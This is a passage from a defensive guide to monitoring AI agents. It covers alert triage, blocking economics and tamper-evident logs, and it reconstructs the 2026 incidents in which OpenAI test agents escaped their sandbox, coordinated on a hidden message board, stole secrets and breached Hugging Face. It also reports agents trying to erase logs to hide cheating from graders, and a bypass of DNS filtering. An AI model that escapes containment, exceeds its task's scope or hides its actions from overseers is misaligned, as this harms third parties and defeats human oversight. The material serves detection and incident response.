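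A second test can raise precision a lot. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, one false alert and 0.17 true ones remain each day, and precision rises to about 15%. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. Two rules that both react to browser automation will be wrong about the same sessions, so requiring both adds little. Comparing an event with the user's request is a better second test because it uses different evidence.

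### An order for triage

An analyst can check most alerts about agents in five steps.

| Step | Question | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Which agent and session caused this, if any? | Process tree |
| Task | Did the user's request require it? | Framework log or captured prompt |
| Target | What could the process read or change? | File and credential events |
| Sequence | What happened just before and after? | All system-level telemetry for the session |
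| Destination | Where did any data go? | Connection, proxy and service logs |

The analyst checks process lineage first because it shows which conversation to read and which developer to ask, but lineage is not a reason to close the alert. The analyst then checks the task, which can explain events that look alarming in isolation. For example, a request to set up Python explains Codex's downloads, but not why it needed `certutil`.

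How urgent an alert is depends on what the command reads, so small differences between commands matter. On the Mac in Elastic's July case, a command used the macOS `security` program to read Claude Code's own login token from the keychain and print it, which is routine, documented behaviour for that agent. Fishbein describes another agent that also needed one token but used the same program to dump the entire keychain to a temporary file. This exposes every stored secret even if the agent wasn't acting maliciously, so the developer should delete the file and find out whether anything else read it.

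If the target is a working credential that the task did not require, the analyst should start replacing it before finishing the last two steps.

To assess the sequence, the analyst looks at what the agent read before the event and what its processes did with the result. In the GStack case, ordinary automation is more likely if the developer's request involved a website that needs a login, the browser then opened that site, and no process wrote the decrypted data to disk. An attack is more likely if the agent visited an unfamiliar web page before the decryption and its processes then created an archive and uploaded data.

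The connection's destination comes last because a permitted host proves little, but sometimes it is enough to tell ordinary work from an attack. One of Intezer's alerts was for a possible reverse shell under Codex, but the PowerShell command was checking for free ports on the local machine and then starting the project's own Python script.

Analysts should record unresolved cases as unresolved. An analyst who has to choose between "attack" and "false positive" will usually choose "false positive", and whoever later reviews the detection rule will then count the case as evidence that the rule is too noisy.

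### Why an agent's descendants should not be exempt

Exempting every process below `claude` or `codex` would remove the false alerts that agents trigger by doing their jobs, but it would also remove the true ones. A hijacked agent is the same signed program with the same name, and the commands an attacker gets it to run are run as its descendants. In the example above, the exemption would remove both the 20 false alerts and the 0.19 true ones.

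Exempting an agent would also help attackers who have not hijacked it. Malware already on the machine could start the real agent with its own prompt, or run under the agent's name if the exemption relies on names.

Exceptions therefore need to be narrower. The Hacker News report on the Sophos study suggests limiting execution rules by the agent's parent process, its workspace or the reputation of the download source, while leaving credential rules in force. Elastic similarly advises adjusting for repeated package installs and other noisy activity by process lineage, but keeping alerts for credential access, persistence and unusual destinations even under an approved agent. The default rules in Falco's *Introducing Prempti* also focus on harmful outcomes such as credential access, exfiltration and reverse shells.

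An exception for GStack could specify the rule, the full chain of programs and their hashes, the machines that need it and an expiry date. Some risk would remain, because a hijacked agent could use the same skill to open the developer's logged-in accounts. The events should therefore stay in the searchable record even when they no longer raise an alert. Sophos has silent rules for this purpose. Evasion made up 38.5% of their hits and command and control 34.0%, quite a different mix from the blocked hits.

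Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* fires when an agent starts with its approval prompts off. In a company where many developers run agents this way, the operator can record the flag for each session and give that session's other alerts higher priority, since nobody approved the individual commands.

### When to alert and when to block

An alert doesn't stop the session, so an attack may finish before anyone reads the alert. In the invented build, the upload finished 0.3 seconds after the key was opened. Blocking can prevent the loss, but then every false alarm interrupts someone's work.

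The choice depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged action is part of an attack, *L* the loss that a block would prevent and an alert would not, and *W* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is worthwhile when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*

With the 0.9% precision calculated above, *L* has to be about 105 times *W* to justify a block. If a wrong block wastes half an hour, the attack would have to create more than about 53 hours of work. A stolen production key could easily do that, so blocking access to one can be justified even when the rule is imprecise. Blocking a connection to an unfamiliar documentation site usually isn't. *W* should also account for how developers react, because people who face 20 wrong blocks a day may turn the protection off.

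| Event under an agent | Initial response | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of only alerting on a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read of a canary credential | Block | A broad file search stops | The search for real secrets continues |
| Unusual program reads a login key | Block | A task waits for an exception | The key may be gone within a second |
| Browser credentials decrypted | Block, with narrow exceptions | Browser automation fails | The thief gets passwords or logged-in sessions |
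| New startup entry or public tunnel | Block on servers, alert on laptops | Legitimate remote access fails | The attacker keeps access until someone responds |
| Connection to a new host | Alert | Builds and research tasks fail often | One upload may succeed |
| Download with a built-in tool | Record, or alert if the source is unfamiliar | Setup takes longer | A harmful program may run |

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that blocks without estimating *q*. It assumes that an agent can attack any security mechanism and that something the agent reads will eventually make it malicious, so it sets fixed limits on what the agent's processes can do. A credential is "visible", meaning that the agent can refer to the file but not read its contents. Downloaded scripts run in a stricter sandbox than the agent's own.

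A third rule depends on what has already happened. Once the agent has read a sensitive file, it may no longer write to any outbound socket:

Read ∈ *P*(*file*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ *P*(*socket*, Agent))

*P* is the set of permissions the agent has for an object, *t* is the time of the read, and □ means "in all future states". The rule allows reading and sending individually and forbids only sending after reading.

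ClawLess translates these permissions into system calls. For example, reading a file covers `read`, `mmap` and `sendfile`. Because `sendfile` copies a file straight to a socket, it needs permission to read the file and write to the socket. An eBPF program runs at the start of every system call and passes the call to a handler that checks the policy. A probe at that point can observe a call but can't block it, so the other part of the design, a user-space kernel such as gVisor, presumably does the blocking. Before enforcement starts, a solver checks that the configuration doesn't contradict the policies. It doesn't check the enforcement software, which Lu and colleagues assume has no vulnerabilities.

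In the invented build, the credential rule would have stopped `stamp.py` from reading the key. It would also have stopped `ssh` from reading it during an ordinary `git fetch` run by the agent, so a trusted program outside the agent would have to log in for the agent. The socket rule is more disruptive. Taken literally, it would cut the agent off from its model as soon as it read a sensitive file, and an exception for the model provider would let the file's contents be sent to the provider.

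Lu and colleagues report no measurements of overhead, attacks stopped or ordinary tasks blocked, so the size of *W* for ClawLess is unknown. Before enforcing any blocking rule, an operator can estimate *W* for it by spending a few weeks logging what the rule would block and having someone review the log.

A blocked action should also raise an alert, because the agent may try another method after a refusal. If Sophos had blocked only `certutil`, Codex would probably have succeeded with `bitsadmin`. A rule against an outcome, such as running any program downloaded from an unapproved source, is harder to get around than a list of forbidden tools. The refusal message can also include an instruction to stop and ask the user, although a hijacked agent may ignore it.

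## What system monitoring caught and missed in recent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had already raised two alerts about agents in the same kind of evaluation. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what their sensors recorded with how their staff responded.

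The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit a software vulnerability. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

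The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could send requests to Artifactory, an internal package service that had one. Flaws in Artifactory let them use it as a relay to the internet.

### Warnings before the intrusion

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board for other agents. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission. On May 26, the log of a separate web cache recorded agents writing to Hugging Face with access tokens that other people had exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that these writes were connected to the July intrusion, and it mentions no alert about them in its report.

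At 20:15 UTC on June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation obtained an administrator's token for Artifactory. Thirteen minutes later they used it to create an administrator account. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services respond. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

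The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigated a monitoring alert the next day and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. The outage exposed a compromise that was almost nine days old. Agents that put less load on the service might have kept their access for longer.

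OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service. The intervals below are calculated from the times in OpenAI's report, all in UTC.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become Artifactory administrators, June 26, 20:15 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5, 19:50 | 8 days 23 hours 35 minutes |
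| Rebuilt service comes online, July 6, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet through it, July 8, 00:06 | 1 day 22 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet, July 8, 00:06 | First secrets leave a Hugging Face production server, July 11, 04:38 | 3 days 4 hours 32 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet, July 8, 00:06 | Alert that starts OpenAI's response, July 19, 12:03 | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes |
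| First secrets leave Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | Alert that starts OpenAI's response, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours 25 minutes |
| Alert, July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluations, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### Eleven days without a reported alert

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between July 8 and July 19, although its logs contained several traces of the agents' activity. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, 35 hours before the first success. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an outbound connection from an agent that had gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox. An alert on the blocked connection would have been useful, because the agent then got out through Artifactory instead.

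The July 19 alert was for unusual identity-related API calls by Artifactory's roles, which are sets of permissions that a service can use. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the activity to the intrusion Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier. The agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's own infrastructure while responders investigated.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
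|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents steal tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the machine beneath an Artifactory container | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an evaluation task by the intended route | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes |

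The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them against the sensors, but an attacker with such credentials may be able to interfere with the record of the attack. Sensor credentials therefore shouldn't be in a store that a monitored workload can reach.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the models had used for messages.

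### Collection, interpretation and escalation

Some of the delay came from missing records. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The reasoning would have been useful evidence because agents sometimes wrote down what they were trying to do, which system-level telemetry cannot show. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

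OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors, so the same system may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. A day's warning might also have been too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The agents first ran code in that customer's application 44 hours before they obtained secrets from Hugging Face.

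Host sensors may have been missing too. From June 29, agents ran commands through plugins on the Artifactory server, under the service's own account. When a package service runs an attacker's commands, unfamiliar child processes usually appear in its process tree. A sensor on the server could have reported them six days before the outage. OpenAI doesn't say whether the server had one. It later decided to add host-level sensors and a common monitoring baseline, which suggests coverage had been uneven.

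A host sensor would have missed much of the message board. After the July rebuild, agents wrote their messages in the names of directories inside Artifactory. System-level monitoring would have shown only one long-running service handling web requests. Artifactory's own log recorded the new directories and probably the new administrator accounts. Operators who monitor a shared service at the system level therefore need that service's log as well. Before the rebuild, even Artifactory's log may not have distinguished the agents, because many of OpenAI's workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

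On June 27, OpenAI had a good record of the activity, but its staff misjudged what it meant. They knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating and moving through the network. The context may have made this seem less serious, since a port sweep is less surprising in a test of hacking ability than in an ordinary build. But the task was to exploit a particular piece of software, which didn't require access to other machines in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the evaluation continue.

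Pausing the evaluations for longer might not have prevented the later intrusion. OpenAI found a full administrator-level compromise on July 5, repaired it and resumed evaluations two days later. The repair removed the old message board, but OpenAI had trained some of the research agents while that board existed, and they soon built another. A longer pause would have helped only if investigators had used it to find out what the agents had learned to do.

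The team that saw the message board in late May and the responders who found it on June 27 had context that was not escalated to the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5. OpenAI says those leaders did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. They treated the incident as a compromised server, although it was also evidence that agents in separate runs were cooperating. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post, published the same day, says "should have".

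All three alerts came on weekends, one on a Saturday in June and two on Sundays in July. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its decisions, but a monitoring plan has to specify who can stop an evaluation on weekends.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

On July 11, a malicious dataset caused a Hugging Face production server to return secrets from its own environment variables. The server's own process opened the file that exposes them, so a rule that alerts only when another process opens it would have missed the read. Less than 12 hours later, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and gained root access on at least one.

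Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separated real signals from routine noise in the company's security telemetry. The system flagged the compromise by correlating several signals, since no single alarm had revealed the attack.

That correlation could have come sooner. The IT services company noze reports in its summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that several layers of monitoring had produced signals, including runtime analysis and the system that collects security logs, but their severity had not risen as it should have during the attack. Individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation, according to an account published by SANS, a security training organisation, and written by a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident.

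Weak signals can still be useful together. If three independent signals each appeared on 5% of ordinary server-days, all three would appear together on one server-day in 8,000. Signals with a common cause, such as a software update, would coincide more often.

The agents' control channel was hard to recognise from its destination. A script on each compromised server fetched new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, which a dataset server has good reason to contact. The script did this every five seconds, and that regularity is a better signal than the hostname, at least on servers that don't normally poll for work. The agents also used public services that host temporary files and capture web requests, so checking domain reputations would have helped little.

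Elastic has matched stages of the attack to its existing rules for host behaviour. This helps find gaps in coverage, but it doesn't show that an analyst would have noticed the resulting alerts. Hugging Face already had signals but didn't give them enough priority.

The published accounts don't give the exact time when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access by then, so it had detected the intrusion within 57 hours and 36 minutes of the first secrets leaving a server. Hugging Face then closed the vulnerable code paths, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

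### Where the 17,600 recovered actions came from

Most of the detail in Hugging Face's reconstruction came from the agents' logs on a machine the company did not own. The agents had taken over the Modal customer's application and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. According to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. They then matched the actions to shell commands and to Hugging Face's own records from its dataset servers, its API and the affected container group.

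Investigators could check the agents' logs against the platform's records. The records could show whether a command had an effect at Hugging Face, while the agents' logs showed what came before it. Without the logs from the external machine, investigators would have had a much less complete account, and a company can't count on an attacker leaving such a record behind.

The total counts only recovered actions, so the real number may be higher. It also covers the whole campaign, including work outside Hugging Face.

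| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and construction of a control channel |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Compromise of Hugging Face's servers and movement between them |
| 12 | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials and access to source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Exfiltration, attempts to keep access, and cleanup |

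About 28% of the 17,600 actions took place on July 9 and 10, before the first secrets left Hugging Face's production servers. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed actions can help a defender because they show what an attacker is trying to reach, so a sensor that records only successful operations would miss some of that evidence.

Even the recorded data was hard to read, because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. Storing captured traffic would therefore not have been enough to establish what had left the network.

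Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another provider. An incident team that plans to use a model this way should first test it on old attack data.

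Some of the evidence was unintentionally misleading. SANS reports that the logs contained agents' monologues and that responders could not distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an attacker's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it couldn't be sure which machines were safe.

The two companies' timelines also differ. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face account, commands ran as root on the external machine from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. The companies may have used different logs or different standards of confirmation. Intervals measured in days are therefore more reliable here than those that depend on an exact hour.

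Credentials and a hostname linked two incidents that OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating separately. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI reported the credentials so that Hugging Face could revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence.

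### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new measures match the failures fairly closely. The company is setting a common monitoring baseline across its research environments, covering identity systems, networks and the software that manages its infrastructure. It is adding host-level sensors to detect unusual workloads and privilege escalation. It also plans to monitor the connections it still permits for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data.

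It is also adding tripwires, which include deceptive resources such as canary credentials, and automated probes that test whether controls still work. Tripwires suit this kind of attacker because the agents collected credentials wherever they found them and tested many, and agents can't easily tell real credentials from fake ones, according to the SANS account. A canary among the 956 secrets could have produced a clear alert at 14:43 on July 19, if it was set to trigger one when retrieved or used.

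OpenAI is developing tools that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

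Those limits would have required a pause by 13:03 on July 19, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. That day's alert came from a different monitoring tool, so the comparison assumes that OpenAI applies the same deadline to infrastructure alerts and that the shutdown works. OpenAI plans to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page, which would make shutdowns depend less on staff being available.

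OpenAI has not published detection rates or false-alarm rates for the new measures. More sensors would probably have shortened the period from July 8 to July 19, but they would not have changed the June 27 decision, because responders had already found the cause by then. The new deadline for pausing an evaluation is more relevant to that decision, because it requires those who want the evaluation to continue to justify continuing it.

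### First signals in other cases

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have crossed boundaries during training or testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The table compares the main incidents by the record that first revealed each one. A blank cell means the published accounts used here do not include that information.

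| Incident | First signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory service, June 2026 | Port-sweep alert | Less than 28 hours after agents became administrators | Traced the activity and let the evaluation continue |
| The same compromise, July 5 | Outage alert | Almost nine days after agents became administrators | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
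| OpenAI's infrastructure, July 19 | Alert on identity-related calls | Eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access | Began to stop evaluations 5 hours 34 minutes later |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Several correlated security signals | At most 58 hours after the first secrets left | Cut access, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines |
| Alibaba's ROME training runs | Firewall alerts | | Matched the alerts to telemetry and training records |
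| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed July 2026 | | At least three months from the first breach to disclosure | |
| OpenAI training run, September 20, 2026 | | | Stopped the run, then paused other work with tools on its most capable models |

ROME is the clearest example of an incident that took several records to explain. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured server or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred, the researchers compared their times with system telemetry and the agent's training records, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The firewall had detected the behaviour, but the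 team needed the other two records to identify the agent as the cause.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026). According to Fiddler AI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Is Every AI Team's Cautionary Tale*, two of the three never noticed. Fiddler AI sells monitoring products and gives no details of those organisations' sensors, so this is weak evidence about why they missed the activity. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't count on an outside victim to report what its agents have done.

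Press Trust of India (2026) reports that in the September incident, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the filtering of domain name lookups and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had published its plan for stronger network controls less than four weeks earlier. Network monitors often neglect name lookups, but this incident is a reason to include them in the same monitoring baseline as web connections.

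## Testing the monitor and keeping records that stand as evidence

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began adding automated probes that check whether its security controls still work. An operator can check a monitor similarly with a coverage test, in which an agent performs harmless actions and the operator counts how many the monitor caught. The results also help after an incident, because an investigator who finds no record of an agent reading a key needs to know whether the monitor would have recorded it.

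### A coverage test with 100 actions

The test needs a short script, a canary credential and a web server that the operator controls. The agent has to run the script, because processes started from the operator's terminal would not test attribution. For each action, the script generates a random code and includes it in the arguments of the program that performs the action. It also writes the code and the time to a separate list, and the operator later searches the monitor's records for each code on that list.

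In this invented result, the script performed five actions 20 times each. The detached process runs in a new session, and its parent exits immediately.

| Action | Performed | Recorded | Attributed to the agent | Alerts expected | Alerts raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a child process | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Start a detached process | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a program in a new container | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
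| Read the canary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Send a request to the test server | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 80 | 40 | 21 |

The sensor recorded 98 of the 100 events, but the monitor attributed only 80 to the agent. It attributed none of the container events, because Docker's background service started those processes and they did not inherit the agent's mark. An alert rule that requires an agent among a process's ancestors would miss everything the agent does in a new container. The totals don't show this gap, so the operator should report the results for each action separately.

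The two unrecorded container events need a different explanation. If the sensor's count of dropped events rose during the test, the buffer probably overflowed. If the count stayed at zero, either the count is wrong or the sensor's hooks do not cover those events.

The missing alerts came from a mistake in the test. The rule for outbound requests fires when an agent contacts a host for the first time in a week, and all 20 requests went to the same host. The operator should repeat this part with a new hostname for each request.

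The operator should also run the script from an ordinary terminal, outside the agent. The monitor should record those actions without attributing any to the agent. If it does attribute some, its marks are spreading to processes outside the agent.

A perfect score on 20 attempts is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the operator would need 299 attempts without a failure. This calculation assumes failures are independent, but event loss comes in bursts, so it is better to spread the attempts over several days than to run them all within a minute.

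The operator should repeat the test during a large parallel build, since sensors that keep up on an idle machine can lose many events under load. The operator should also repeat it after every update to the kernel, the agent, the sensor, the sandbox or the alert rules. Repeated testing is needed because, according to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so no single change looks like the one that needs a test.

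### Using eBPF to judge attacks on agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues used system-level telemetry to decide whether test attacks on four open-source agents had succeeded. They needed to observe each attack's effect as it happened, because an agent's own reply is poor evidence of success and a later action may undo the effect before the machine is checked.

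They installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot of the clean, configured system. Before each attempt, they restored the snapshot so that files left by earlier attempts could not affect the new one. They then started the agent and attached a set of eBPF programs. Each program watched one type of event and compared it with a policy, such as a list of paths where writing was allowed. An attempt ended when the target event occurred or time ran out.

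Their monitor initially had the same weakness as the one in the invented coverage test. It followed a single process, so it could miss that process's children, as well as containers, which Docker started under a different parent. The researchers extended it to follow new child processes and all Docker-related commands on the machine. They report that this worked for every combination of agents, sub-agents and containers they tested, but they give no count of missed events. In the negative results, an event that the monitor missed would look the same as a defence that worked. A coverage test before the experiment would help to tell the two apart.

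The study used 16 attack scenarios, not all of which applied to every agent. It counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Scenarios that applied | Scenarios resisted | Sandbox scenarios resisted, out of 5 | Protected its log files from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 | No |
| IronClaw | 12 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Nanobot | 15 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
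| NemoClaw | 16 | 5 | 4 | No |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default and resisted none of the sandbox scenarios, while the other three resisted nearly all of them. The results apply to the versions and recommended settings of spring 2026, so a stricter configuration might do better.

The log results matter most to anyone who relies on a framework log as evidence. On three of the four agents, someone who could only send the agent messages could get its log files changed. Pirch and colleagues explain that most such agents write a simple log file that tools and add-on skills can overwrite. They recommend letting only the agent's runtime write to the log, and using append-only or tamper-evident storage.

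### Blind spots to write down in advance

A coverage test can only examine actions that someone thought to include. Researchers' reports of their own monitors' limitations are a good place to find more. Cui and colleagues, for example, list local sockets and shared memory among the channels that Agent-Warden does not yet follow.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, notes that agents influence one another through the meaning of text, which the kernel does not interpret. A sensor can record that an agent read a file, but not that a sentence in the file changed its plan, and adding hooks would not remove this limitation.

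| Blind spot | What the telemetry may lack | Other evidence that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Some file input and output paths | Individual reads and writes | The record of the file being opened |
| Memory shared between processes | Data that passes from one process to another | Records of what each process did before and after |
| Text that one agent leaves for another | The influence of the text | Framework logs and the logs of shared services |
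| Other machines | Everything after the local connection | Those machines' own logs |
| A compromised kernel | Possibly anything after the compromise | Network records and copies made earlier |

Sardianos and colleagues propose that an operator seal a "readiness profile" before the agents start work. It lists the monitored channels, the known unmonitored ones, the alert thresholds and the retention periods. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. A small team can do much the same with a dated document that also includes the latest coverage results, if it keeps a copy where neither the agent nor its operator can change it.

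### When agents try to alter their logs

OpenAI found direct evidence that logs need protection from agents. It reviewed the models involved in the Hugging Face incident and found that they sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs. The models stated openly in their written reasoning that they were trying to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated to get an answer. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors saw, and it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

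This is reassuring about the attempts OpenAI found, but an attempt that succeeded completely might have left nothing to find. The review also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that tampered without writing about it. OpenAI does not explain why the attempts failed, but a likely reason is that the graders and monitors read copies that the agents could not reach.

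*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. The paper recommends append-only storage and chained records for this purpose.

The simplest protection is still to send each record to another machine immediately. The agent's account should have no access to that machine, and the sensor's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. Whoever runs the agent should not be the only administrator of the stored records, since that person may later have a reason to change them.

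### Hash chains and disappearing keys

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*i = H(*m*i ‖ *h*i−1)

*m*i is record *i*, *h*i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function that produces the fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two inputs. If someone changes record 40 in a log of 100, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute record 41's fingerprint.

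Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from record 40 onwards. The operator therefore has to keep recent fingerprints on another machine. If that machine already holds *h*100, the recalculated chain will not match it. The same check reveals if someone has deleted the last records. If the sensor sends a fingerprint every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last minute of records without detection.

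*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agent actions built around such a chain. In tests on synthetic workloads, the recorder detected every edited, deleted or reordered record and raised no false alarms. It added a median of about 48 microseconds per event. At that rate, a recorder that handles one event at a time could process about 20,000 events a second, which is plenty for tool calls but far too few for recording every system call on a busy machine.

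Bindschaedler and colleagues' design can also publish fingerprints on a public blockchain, so that two organisations in a dispute can check the record without trusting each other. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for audits within one organisation.

Nitro, a Linux logging system, signs records inside the kernel to protect them before they leave the machine. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe how it keeps a running signature that covers all records so far:

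*T*i = Sign(*K*i, *m*i, *T*i−1)

After signing record *i*, Nitro replaces the secret key *K*i with a new one and overwrites the old key. An intruder who gains root a moment later finds only the current key, which cannot produce valid signatures for earlier records. The auditor keeps a copy of the starting key on another machine and can use it to recreate the whole sequence of keys and compare the final signature. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro lost almost no events, while other loggers lost 31% to 98% under the same load.

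Neither method can show that records made after an intruder takes control of the machine are genuine, because the intruder can then sign false records with the current key.

### Clocks and signs of life

Investigators often combine records from several machines, so the clocks have to agree. In the earlier example of a permitted upload, `curl` connected to the proxy at 14:20:07.38, and the proxy logged the request 10 milliseconds later. If the proxy's clock had been 50 milliseconds slow, the request would have appeared to come before the connection that carried it. All machines should synchronise with the same time source, and each should regularly record how far its clock is from that source. The sensor should also store the time since the machine started, because that value does not jump when someone corrects the system clock.

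A quiet machine and a dead sensor can produce the same empty log. To make the difference visible, the sensor can send a health message at a fixed interval, such as every 30 seconds, even if nothing has happened. A useful message contains:

- the number of events recorded and dropped since the last message
- the hooks that are attached and the versions of the sensor and its rules
- the current clock error
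- the latest fingerprint in the hash chain

The receiving machine raises an alert if two or three messages in a row fail to arrive. The alert has to come from the receiver, since a stopped sensor can't report that it has stopped.

Sequence numbers reveal smaller gaps. Sardianos and colleagues give each record on a channel the next number, so a missing record leaves a gap as soon as the next one arrives. If record 5,041 follows record 5,000, then 40 records are missing. The sensor should assign the numbers inside the kernel, before records enter the buffer. If it assigns them afterwards, records the buffer dropped never receive a number and leave no gap.

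These checks, together with a recent coverage test, can support a cautious negative claim, for example that no process opened the key file by a monitored route between 10:00 and 10:15.

### One alleged key theft as a chain of claims

Suppose the company in the invented build wants to show that its agent stole the developer's login key. That accusation combines five claims, each of which needs its own evidence and has a rival explanation.

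| Claim | Record needed | Rival explanation |
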